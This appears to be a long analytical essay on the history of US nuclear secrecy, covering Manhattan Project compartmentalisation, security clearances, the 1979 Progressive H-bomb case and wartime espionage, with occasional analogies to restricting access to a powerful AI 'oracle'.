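Leo Szilard, who had started the campaign for secrecy in 1939, became one of the harshest critics of compartments. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that they had cost the United States most of a year. He said American scientists should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for a bomb, but nobody was in a position to connect the pieces. British scientists, who worked without compartments, "put two and two together" and passed their conclusions to Washington in the middle of 1941. Szilard thought that without this delay the bomb would most likely have been ready before the invasion of Europe.

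Nobody can test that claim, and Szilard was not neutral. But in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Quist also thinks secrecy probably delayed the American effort significantly. He points to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, who failed to circulate a draft of the British findings, and to Gregory Breit, who was secretive about his own part of the research.

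Thermal diffusion is a better-documented case. The Naval Research Laboratory had been developing this method of enriching uranium since before 1942, and Groves knew by December 1942 that the laboratory had a pilot plant running. The Manhattan Project didn't adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, it did so only because at least two scientists broke the rules and told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, about the Navy's work. Los Alamos then formally requested the information it already had. An Army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week.

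The best-known story about safety is less well supported. Harold Urey, a chemist on the project, testified that workers at the Y-12 enrichment plant in Oak Ridge learned that their uranium solutions could start an accidental chain reaction only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But in 1988 John Googin told Quist that the staff had already known of the danger and designed their equipment accordingly. In his account, the visitor persuaded them to add a larger safety margin, but later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

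The compartments did less harm than they could have because people ignored the rules. Szilard said that men from other sites would drop into his office and tell him things he wasn't supposed to know, since "we would rather violate rules than slow down our work". They asked only that he not tell the Army where he had heard it. This makes the wartime record hard to interpret, because the bomb project succeeded with compartments that leaked and might have gone more slowly if everyone had obeyed.

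The compartments hid the project's details much better than its existence, which Urey said had been "quite obvious" to scientific friends who weren't working on it. Oppenheimer, testifying in late 1945, thought that every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing. The *Minerals Yearbook* for 1943 reported that a secret government programme had greatly stimulated uranium production.

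### The exception at Los Alamos

Scientists inside Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, shared information more freely. Oppenheimer argued that they couldn't solve the problem without talking to one another, and Groves reluctantly let them. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first arrivals a series of lectures on the whole task, including its purpose. Later the scientific staff held a regular colloquium, where they heard about problems in other divisions.

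In return, the Army tightened security around the laboratory. Censors read the mail, staff needed permission to travel, and elaborate rules governed what Los Alamos could exchange with the project's laboratory in Chicago. In effect, Groves had replaced many small compartments with one large, remote one.

This was probably the right choice, because the parts of the design depended on one another, but it also meant that a single disloyal scientist could learn a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union. The size of a compartment is always a compromise between the risk of hindering the work and the risk of exposing too much to a spy. Groves could set the size by the kind of work, allowing free discussion among the designers but imposing tight limits in the factories, where most workers could follow instructions without knowing what they were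 making. An oracle's users may be harder to sort this way, because the people with the best reason to ask wide-ranging questions would also learn the most from the answers.

### Access permits for private companies

The 1954 Atomic Energy Act invited private companies to build reactors, but much of what they needed to know was still secret. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission offered *access permits*, which let a company read some Restricted Data for its own business. The permits were a middle ground between keeping information inside the government and opening it to everyone.

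The permits covered data on civilian uses of atomic energy but not weapon design. A company had to explain how it would use the information. A potential use in its trade or profession was enough for Confidential data, but Secret data required a stronger case. Employees who would read the material needed clearances, L for Confidential data and Q for Secret, and the company had to protect what it received. It could apply the information but not publish it.

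Need to know meant something very different under the permits than it does under the 2026 order. Under the order, the engineer at Los Alamos has to be helping with a government function. A permit holder could seek information because it hoped to make money from reactors. The government still chose the subjects and checked the readers, but it accepted a private purpose as a reason for access.

The permit system suited a period in which officials expected to release much of the information anyway. Permits served as a halfway stage between secrecy and publication, and companies needed them less as officials declassified reactor technology. That may be their most useful feature as a precedent. An oracle's operator could let vetted companies use a new result in chemistry, for example, while officials decided whether it was safe to publish. Permits would work less well for a result that nobody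 ever expected to release, because each new permit would add to the number of people who knew it.

### Britain's exclusion and return

Rules about who may know a secret also apply to foreign governments. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and a group of British scientists went to Los Alamos. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this sharing. It barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were in place, and its controls on Restricted Data left no legal way to share weapon designs. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec agreement when they voted, because it was secret.

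The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Because Britain had been removed from the list of permitted readers, it had to repeat work that its ally had already done, but it could still use what its scientists remembered from Los Alamos.

American attitudes changed after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. By then Britain had also begun testing hydrogen bombs. In July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and the two governments signed a defence agreement that allowed them to exchange weapon design information again. The amended law lets an ally receive such information only if it has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The Department of Energy's 2026 order still allows foreign nationals to see weapon data only under such formal agreements.

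The test makes some sense, because a country that can already build the weapon gains less from being told how, so sharing with it adds less danger than sharing with a beginner. But the test also rewards an ally for building a bomb, which conflicts with the law's aim of limiting the spread of that knowledge. A government that restricted a powerful oracle to its own citizens would face a similar problem. Its capable allies would have a strong reason to build their own oracles, and once they had them, the case for excluding those allies would be much weaker.

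### What does a clearance test?

Before someone receives a clearance, investigators check the applicant's records and interview people who know them. Officials then weigh factors such as foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct, honesty and previous handling of secrets. For Energy Department clearances, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the background checks and the department makes the decision, according to the Department of Energy's *Other Defense Activities* budget document.

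Background checks can identify people who have behaved badly before or who would be easy to bribe or blackmail. They are much less effective at identifying a person with a clean record who acts from conviction, and they can't predict a change of mind ten years later. They also don't measure judgement, so an honest chemist may pass every check and still repeat something dangerous at a conference because she doesn't see its significance.

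The government tries to catch changes in people after it clears them. Investigators used to reopen each case every few years. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says that DCSA replaced these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026 with *continuous vetting*, which relies mainly on automated checks of records. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 that quarter. Automated checks can find an arrest or a bankruptcy, but they can't detect a secret change of loyalty because it leaves no record.

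The number of cleared people matters because even a good test fails occasionally. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, according to its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). About 2.9 million of them had access, and about 1.4 million were eligible at the Top Secret level. The total had peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming Security Clearance Policy*. Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, from a recruitment site, attributes a figure of 3.7 million to an ODNI report for 2023.

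If only one in 10,000 of the people eligible for Top Secret information were willing to betray it, that would be nearly 140 people. This rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. With so many people eligible, much of the protection has to come from need-to-know rules and compartments, which limit what each person could give away.

The number of people who hold Q and L clearances is harder to determine. GAO examined seven agencies' reports to ODNI for one quarter of 2024 and found that five, including the Energy Department, had given different totals for their cleared staff in two fields that should have matched.

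How long a clearance takes is also uncertain, though times seem to be improving. According to the Performance Accountability Council, from April to June 2026 DCSA took an average of 82 days to investigate a high-risk case, the tier that includes Top Secret and Q clearances, and 57 days for the moderate-risk tier, which includes Secret and L. In the previous quarter, the whole process averaged 148 days for high-risk cases and 85 for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 75 and 40. Those whole-process averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, reports that officials now take longer to decide a case than investigators take to investigate it.

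The trend is uncertain. Of the timing statistics GAO analysed, 86 per cent were inaccurate, largely because DCSA had incorrectly excluded slow cases. Published figures for 2020 to 2024 therefore made the process look faster than it was. Agencies also reduce the effect of delays by letting people start work after a preliminary decision. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted can do this, although only about half of agencies supplied data.

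A full investigation at the Top Secret level costs an agency outside the Defense Department $5,890 in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Jones in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists continuous vetting at $91.80 a year per person. These sums are modest for a weapons laboratory, or for an AI company that had to clear its researchers, as some people have proposed. But clearing a million users of an oracle at this level would cost about $5.9 billion, and most of them would wait months before they could ask their first sensitive question. An operator would probably have to reserve full investigations for a small group and find a cheaper check for everyone else.

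### Secret data in the cloud

For most of the nuclear age, guards and locked safes helped enforce the rules on who could read secret documents. Software now does some of this work. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons complex, announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud authorised to process such data across the whole enterprise. It will connect distant laboratories and factories and let them use the same tools. It will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research.

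The announcement gives few details about how the system separates its users, but the Department of Energy order issued five weeks later sets the standard. Weapon data is allowed only on networks that limit each item to people with the right clearance, a need to know it and any Sigma authorisation it requires. The order bans all Sigma data from SIPRNet, the military's main network for Secret information.

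This system is the closest existing model for controlling an oracle's answers, and it has some advantages over paper. Administrators can withdraw a person's access in seconds, and the system can log every file they open. But a mistake in the settings could expose a document to every connected site at once, whereas a careless engineer with a paper copy might have shown it to one colleague.

The AI projects raise a harder problem, because such network controls work on files that already have markings. A model that answers questions about weapons writes new text, perhaps drawing on files from different compartments. Administrators could restrict it to files that the person asking may already open, but it would then miss the connections between compartments, which was Szilard's complaint. If they let it read more widely, it might produce an answer that the person has no right to see. The order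 also requires somebody to review all newly created weapon data for Sigma content, which would include every answer about weapons.

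## What did the 1979 Progressive case decide?

Clearances and compartments bind only people who have agreed to them. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had no clearance and had signed no secrecy agreement when he set out in 1978 to learn how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop him and *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from printing what he had worked out. A federal judge blocked the article, and the ban lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

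### Morland's research

Morland (2005) describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist. He wanted a model warhead that he could open in front of the environmental activists he lectured to, so that the bomb would seem real. Later he also wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues note in *Born Secret* (1981) that he had taken only a few science courses at university. Their account of the case is detailed but not neutral, because all four, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, had commented on Morland's draft and given evidence against the ban.

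Morland began by asking a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anybody knew the secret. A student from Oak Ridge, where the government makes bomb components, gave him a partly correct answer. Morland also compared the diagrams in two encyclopedias. *The Progressive* then gave him an assignment and $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made parts for the bomb. He showed diagrams to people who might know the truth and noted their corrections. In Los Alamos in November 1978, a Manhattan Project veteran's casual remark about one of the encyclopedia diagrams gave Morland the idea he was missing.

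So his sources were public in that nobody needed a clearance to reach them, but some were people with inside knowledge who said slightly more than they meant to. Two government experts later charged in a secret filing that someone with access to classified designs must have helped him. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the experts' analysis and found nothing to justify the charge, and the government never prosecuted anyone over it.

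The magazine sent drafts to outside reviewers, and one draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years he had challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, and none had succeeded. He telephoned the magazine and urged the editors not to publish. When they refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

According to the findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the magazine delivered its own copy of the article to the department on 27 February 1979, with a letter asking officials to check its technical accuracy. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, told them at a meeting that the article contained Secret Restricted Data. He offered to help them rewrite those parts, which made up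 about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the following day.

### The restraining order and the affidavits

The judge in Madison withdrew, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order. He told the hearing that he would want to think hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda, and that he saw no substantial harm to the magazine in a delay.

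Many editors were sympathetic to him at first. An editorial in the *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price", but two weeks later the paper decided that the government had failed to prove its case. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, telephoned several leading newspapers that weekend. When one editor asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article itself, Schlesinger said he was worried about both and that "either would be sufficient".

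Both sides had until 26 March to file sworn statements, and Warren decided the case on those and the lawyers' arguments. The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would increase the risk of more countries getting hydrogen bombs. Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist who advised the government, swore that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons, and that Morland's article went far beyond anything in print. Officials had cut material from Hans Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Bethe agreed with Rosengren and believed that Morland's article would substantially speed up the work of countries that did not yet have the weapon.

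The magazine's main technical witness was Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, who had never worked on weapons. He swore that any competent physicist could reach the article's ideas from a published encyclopedia diagram, "not within years, but within hours". Seven other physicists supported him. So did Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who called some of Rosengren's statements misleading and partly wrong. Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist, thought the article contained far too little for a country to build the weapon, but could shorten the time needed.

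Tsipis was probably closest to the truth. Postol had read Morland's article before he judged how easy its ideas were, and a solution usually looks easy to someone who has already seen it. DeVolpi and colleagues admit that a couple of the draft's concepts had not occurred to them, though none of them had ever tried to solve the problem. Rathjens's students had tried and failed, but they were studying political science. Only a government's own team of physicists could have used the answer, and none of this evidence shows how long such a team would have needed to find it.

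### The defence's case

The defence first argued that the facts were already public, so the Act did not cover them and printing them again could not injure the United States. It relied on an earlier espionage case in which Judge Learned Hand had held that a foreign country gains no "advantage", in the legal sense, from a condensed and rearranged version of information it could already obtain. Morland added that anyone seeking the secret for a foreign government would be better qualified than he was and would get better answers sooner.

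The lawyers also argued that Congress had not meant the statute to authorise prior restraint, and that if it had, the law was too vague and broad to be constitutional. A group of news organisations asked the court whether anyone could lawfully describe the blast at Hiroshima. Many writers had done so, but earlier publication does not prove that officials have declassified a fact, so a careful writer cannot know whether a sentence is legal. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the definition of forbidden information depended on officials' ad hoc judgement.

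The case also raised the claim that a technical idea is speech like any other. Morland's lawyers described the article as political speech about secrecy and the arms race. Morland argued that the government used a myth of secrecy to stifle debate, and he wanted to prove it by showing that an amateur could learn the most famous secret. The demonstration worked only if his description was accurate. He quoted Oppenheimer's remark that no responsible person offers an opinion where he believes somebody else knows the truth and he does not. Morland reasoned that, if so, officials can silence critics merely by appearing to know something the critics don't.

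DeVolpi and colleagues give a more practical example. In the late 1970s the United States was considering a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, and weapons scientists told Congress that the country needed tests to keep its existing warheads reliable. Outsiders could not assess that claim without some idea of how the warheads worked.

The government answered that technical information about weapons would not improve political debate. On appeal it argued more broadly that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, does not protect technical information. This argument would have affected much more than nuclear weapons. The *Chicago Tribune* pointed out that public disputes often depend on technical questions, and that technical speech would then have less protection than other speech.

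The defence's claim that the public needed these particular details was weaker. When the Argonne physicists first read the draft, they thought Morland could have made his case against secrecy with much less specific material. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, told the court much the same, although he had not seen the article.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

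The government conceded that some of the information was already in print. But it argued that facts which are harmless separately can become dangerous when somebody has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them, and that the law could treat the result as secret even if every fact in it was public.

This argument is worth taking seriously because the public literature suggested several possible designs, and most readers could not tell which was right. An article that picks out the correct one saves its readers the work of testing the others. Warren gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine. Very few of the magazine's readers could have done that calculation.

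A selection helps readers only if they have reason to trust it. Morland was an amateur, and the Argonne physicists who checked his draft could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon. A foreign weapons designer would have had the same problem, at least until the American government went to court, which gave the designer a reason to trust the draft.

The argument that a synthesis can be secret when its parts are public also has no obvious limit, because textbooks, review articles and most investigative reports are syntheses of public facts. A writer could break the law using only a library and not find out until an official had read the draft. The government answered that a court would examine each case and ask what practical difference the new publication made.

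### How Warren reached his decision

In March, Warren had to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep the article out of print until a full trial. To get one, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order. Warren also had to consider the public interest and weigh the potential harm to each side.

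Warren accepted the heavy presumption against prior restraint and looked for an exception in two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court overturned an order against a newspaper but left room for a few exceptions in wartime. It remarked that nobody would question that a government could stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troop transports or the location of soldiers. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Warren took his second test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, which one other justice joined. Stewart would have allowed a ban only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation.

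Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in the public realm. He no longer thought, as he had suggested on 9 March, that the magazine was about to print a do-it-yourself recipe, because a country would still need a large industry and a group of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and build the bomb sooner. Only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the secret was harder to obtain than the defence claimed.

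Warren gave three reasons for treating the Pentagon Papers differently. First, they described events three to twenty years in the past. Second, the government had given no convincing reason why they affected national security, apart from possible embarrassment. The third difference, which he called the "most vital", was that the case against *The Progressive* rested on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibits the disclosure of Restricted Data and authorises courts to prevent it.

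The statute applies to someone with "reason to believe" that the data will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. The government argued that its officials had given the editors that reason by telling them the article was secret. Erwin Knoll, the editor, and Samuel Day, the managing editor, swore that they did not believe the data would do either, and Knoll was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the country. Warren quoted Knoll's statement but still found that the defendants had reason to believe, because he had concluded that not all of the data was public. He therefore seems to have judged the editors by what the facts gave them grounds to believe, regardless of what they actually believed. On that reading, sincerity gives an author little protection, and even less after an official warning.

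He also ruled that the statute, as applied to this case, was neither vague nor too broad, and that its ban on communicating data covered printing it in a magazine.

Having found a likely violation, Warren applied the tests. He compared the article to news of troop movements because war had changed since 1931 and a nuclear attack might come without warning. This stretches *Near* a long way, since the United States was not at war, and an enemy can act on a sailing date within days, whereas a country that read Morland's article would still have needed years of work. The case also fit Stewart's test poorly. Warren found that the article "could" help other countries, and his legal conclusions refer to the "likelihood" of harm, where Stewart had written "surely". In Warren's defence, nobody can withdraw a published design, so the secret would be lost immediately even if the resulting bomb took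 years to build.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Warren then compared the consequences of the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly banning the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights and the public's right to know, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody could correct the error or exercise any right. He called this difference the "disparity of risk", and it was probably the deciding factor in the case.

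Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes is a reasonable way to think about irreversible harm, but a judge needs to know how likely each mistake is as well as how bad it would be. Warren never estimated the probability that the article would lead to a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. For the article to cause such a war, a government would have had to want the weapon, lack the ideas, learn them from *The Progressive*, build the bomb and then use it. If a bad enough outcome could justify a ban however unlikely it was, the same argument would justify banning almost any publication about weapons.

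He also considered the harm from a ban small because it would be temporary and would cover only the technical passages. *Scientific American* disagreed in a brief to the court, arguing that a delay can amount to a denial when the public needs information for an upcoming decision.

The ACLU suggested that Warren appoint independent experts, but he declined because he thought they would only add to the opinions on both sides. After reading all the affidavits, he concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could disagree completely about the case. A judge who can't tell which experts are right will naturally give more weight to the size of the possible disaster.

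Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction and first offered mediation, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer would get clearances and try to agree on cuts to the article within ten days. The Federation had warned that similar disputes might arise in other fields, such as recombinant DNA, which might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish but that the public badly needed to discuss. The magazine's editors and lawyers unanimously refused mediation, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report of 28 March 1979. Their lawyer told the court that First Amendment rights were not negotiable. Warren issued the injunction on 26 March and ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article.

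### What the lawsuit gave away

The government could not ask for a ban on Morland's article without revealing that the information in it was essentially correct. It conceded in a secret memorandum that the lawsuit and its circumstances "confirm" this. Its public affidavits had already done so. From March 1979, a foreign scientist who would otherwise have had only one amateur's guess could have read sworn statements from senior officials that the guess was good.

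The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain that officials had confirmed something nobody could have deduced from public information. After five or six weeks, his committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it anyway.

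The secret filings narrowed the search further. Morland and the editors had decided not to seek clearances, so only their lawyers could read the classified evidence, and the lawyers could not discuss it with them. In a closed filing, one defence lawyer guessed that the government wanted to protect three concepts. The department's classification director confirmed that there were three and corrected the lawyer's list. The dispute then centred on those three concepts. When the case ended, officials released many of the documents with only some deletions.

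Even the deletions could reveal information. Postol's evidence came in two parts, one public and one secret. When officials released a censored version of the secret part, they removed the page numbers from its references. The public part still gave the same references with their page numbers, so a reader who compared the two could see which pages the government considered sensitive.

The lawsuit also encouraged people to look for the secret elsewhere. In May a researcher for the ACLU searched the Los Alamos library, found a report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf, and posted copies to newspapers. Officials had declassified it by mistake years earlier. The defence asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was out. By then both sides had agreed in writing that a second report, also declassified by mistake, contained all three concepts.

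Warren refused in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979). He held that accidentally declassifying a document does not put it into the public domain, and that nobody could tell whether a foreign agent had read these reports before officials removed them. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation. He also revealed that in March he had thought two of the three concepts might already be public, so the ban had depended on the third.

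He explained why the speculation did not matter by quoting an earlier ruling, which said that readers treat rumours with caution but tend to believe an official who is in a position to know. This sensible distinction helps explain why a secret can still be worth protecting after newspapers print it. But it also counts against the lawsuit, because the officials who swore that Morland was right were in a position to know.

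Morland learned a good deal from the case. He collected possible corrections from press coverage, an anonymous letter, the Los Alamos report and finally the released court papers. He concluded that some of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were wrong, and published a full page of corrections a month after the article appeared. The ban delayed his article by half a year but made his eventual account more accurate.

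### Charles Hansen's letter

In June the magazine's lawyers asked the appeal court for an early hearing. It would not hear them before September, so they went to the U.S. Supreme Court (1979), which turned them down on 2 July. The Supreme Court held that they had given up whatever right they had to an urgent hearing, because they had waited almost three months to ask for one and had taken 81 days over their own brief. It did not consider whether the ban was constitutional. Justices White and Brennan dissented because they thought an appeal court should review a ban on publication without unnecessary delay.

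Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest for amateurs to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The first entry that the Department of Energy classified would win. In August he sent Senator Charles Percy a letter that described his own design and complained that the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had revealed sensitive information about such weapons. The department classified the letter and obtained an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from printing it. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper that the order did not cover, printed it in full.

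The government gave up the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department would ask the courts to lift the orders against both *The Progressive* and the student newspaper. Knoll said the case had cost his magazine $150,000 so far. The magazine published Morland's article unaltered in its November issue.

Hansen's letter shows what an amateur could put together once the lawsuit had drawn attention to the subject. He had no clearance and had not seen Morland's article, but he wrote after five months of publicity, and his letter cited a newspaper story about the report from the Los Alamos shelf. The letter is therefore weaker evidence that he could have worked out the secret before the lawsuit.

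The government said it withdrew because the letter had made the case pointless. Morland doubted this because he thought the letter contained obvious errors. The government's position had changed since June, when it insisted that two of its own weapons reports, which had sat on open shelves for years, did not justify lifting the ban. In September it treated the letter, a hobbyist's rougher version, as reason to drop the case. The difference may be that officials could take the reports off the shelf but could not recall a newspaper. But the appeal court had just heard arguments, and much of the press had turned against the government. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that the government was relieved to end the case without damage to the born-secret doctrine.

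The outcome also weakened the case for authors cooperating with the government. Littlewood, in *H-bomb secrets and prior restraint*, thought *The Progressive* had made a mistake by submitting its article to the government. The magazine asked officials to check its facts and spent six months under a court order. The *Press Connection* printed first, and in September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

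### How much of a precedent is it?

The case produced a preliminary order from one federal district court. Warren decided that the government would probably win at trial, but no trial was held. No appeals court reviewed his reasoning, because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979).

Later summaries sometimes overstate what the case decided. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* says the appeal court vacated the injunction. That could suggest that the judges disagreed with Warren, but the court's own entry doesn't support this. The encyclopedia also describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for decisions about classification. Other judges may find it persuasive, but a district court's opinion does not bind them.

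Warren accepted most of the government's position on the born-secret doctrine. He agreed that an article by a private citizen, written partly from public sources, could contain Restricted Data, and that a court could ban it under the Act. But he said he would have issued the injunction even without the statute, because the likely harm was so serious. A later court could therefore reject the doctrine and still agree with the result. No higher court has used this case to uphold the doctrine or strike it down.

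## How fast did nuclear secrets get out?

How long a secret lasts depends a great deal on who is trying to learn it. When *The Progressive* printed Howard Morland's article in November 1979, the idea behind the hydrogen bomb was 28 years old, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested weapons that used it. For most of that time, the American government was keeping the design from its own public and from countries without the weapon, while its main rival already had it. Information about the fission bomb got out faster. Soviet intelligence had a description of the design at about the time of the first test, and the public got an official history of the project four weeks later.

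It also depends on the route. Nuclear information got out in four ways:

- *Espionage.* Somebody inside passes information to a foreign government, which then has its own reasons to keep it secret.
- *Official release.* The government publishes the information itself, usually on purpose but sometimes by mistake, as with the weapons reports on the open shelves at Los Alamos. Dropping the bomb on Hiroshima was a release too, since every government could then see that such a weapon worked.
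- *Inference from public facts.* An outsider reasons from what is in print, as Morland did, or from what is missing. The Soviet specialist who noticed the gap in American journals was Georgii Flerov, a young physicist, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.
- *Independent rediscovery.* Scientists elsewhere do the physics for themselves. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* points out that after 1939 any well-versed physicist could see the scientific basis for a chain reaction, so nobody had to leak it.

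### The dates

Times for the fission bomb in the table start from the first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Times for the hydrogen bomb start from March 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam of Los Alamos set out the two-stage design. "Implosion" is the more advanced of the two wartime fission designs. It uses explosives to compress a plutonium core.

| Weapon | Event | Date | Years from start | Main route |
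|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Moscow learns of British and American plans | September 1941 | −3.8 | Espionage |
| Fission | Moscow receives the implosion design | 1945 | About 0 | Espionage |
| Fission | The public gets an official history | August 1945 | 0.1 | Official release |
| Fission | Soviet test | August 1949 | 4.1 | Espionage, official release and Soviet research |
| Fission | The public hears about implosion | March 1951 | 5.7 | Official release, for a spy trial |
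| Hydrogen | Soviet test | November 1955 | 4.7 | Disputed |
| Hydrogen | British test | November 1957 | 6.7 | Mostly rediscovery |
| Hydrogen | Chinese test | June 1967 | 16.3 | Mostly rediscovery |
| Hydrogen | French test | August 1968 | 17.5 | Rediscovery, perhaps with a hint |
| Hydrogen | Public account in print | September 1979 | 28.5 | Inference, helped by a lawsuit |

The time between two countries' first tests is a poor measure of how fast secrets leaked. A government may know how to build a weapon before it can test one, because it must also produce the material. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American fission test, even though it had stolen the design. It took only three years to match the first American hydrogen bomb test, of November 1952, though nobody has shown that it stole the central idea.

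Klaus Fuchs, the best-known Soviet source on the hydrogen bomb, could not have passed on the Teller-Ulam design. He left Los Alamos in 1946 and confessed in January 1950, more than a year before Teller and Ulam came up with it. He did hand over earlier American work on the hydrogen bomb, and historians disagree about whether it helped Soviet physicists find the design. Another theory, which Soviet veterans of the programme have denied, is that they learned the design from the radioactive debris of the 1952 American test.

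Britain tested its hydrogen bomb while American law still barred the US from sharing weapon design information with it, so the time Britain took probably reflects its own scientists' work more than any leak. The French case is less clear. Pierre Billaud, a physicist who worked on the French bomb, later wrote that a hint from a British official in 1967 confirmed which of the French team's own ideas was right. If so, the French received very little information, but at a time when they needed it.

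In both cases, rival governments learned the secret long before the public did. Moscow had the implosion design about six years before David Greenglass, one of the spies who had supplied information about it, described it at a trial in New York. A public account of the hydrogen bomb's design came almost 24 years after the Soviet test.

### The spies

Soviet intelligence heard about the bomb before the Manhattan Project existed. The first report, in September 1941, probably came from John Cairncross, though he denied it in 1993. Cairncross was private secretary to a British official who saw discussions of the subject. Donald Maclean, another Briton spying for the Soviets, sent a report at around the same time.

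American security officers did stop some of the spying that followed. In February 1943 they learned of Soviet approaches to physicists at the radiation laboratory in Berkeley. They put the scientists under surveillance and had some of them drafted so that the military could post them away from sensitive work. In early 1944 the project dismissed several employees of its Chicago laboratory on suspicion of passing secrets. But at Los Alamos, officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail without catching any spies, as Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*.

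There were at least four spies at Los Alamos. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, was the most damaging by almost any account. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, a Los Alamos historical article, explains that Fuchs was unusual even among senior scientists because he understood both uranium enrichment and bomb design. He had worked out the theory of the control system for an enrichment plant before he came to the laboratory, where he could attend meetings that covered every division's work. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet weapons scientists, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs.

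Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944, aged 19, and offered his help. According to KGB files quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, he explained that only the Soviet Union "could be trusted with such a terrible thing". The FBI identified him in the early 1950s from decrypted Soviet cables, but he admitted nothing under questioning, and the government would not expose the codebreaking in court. He was never charged, and the public learned his name only in the 1990s.

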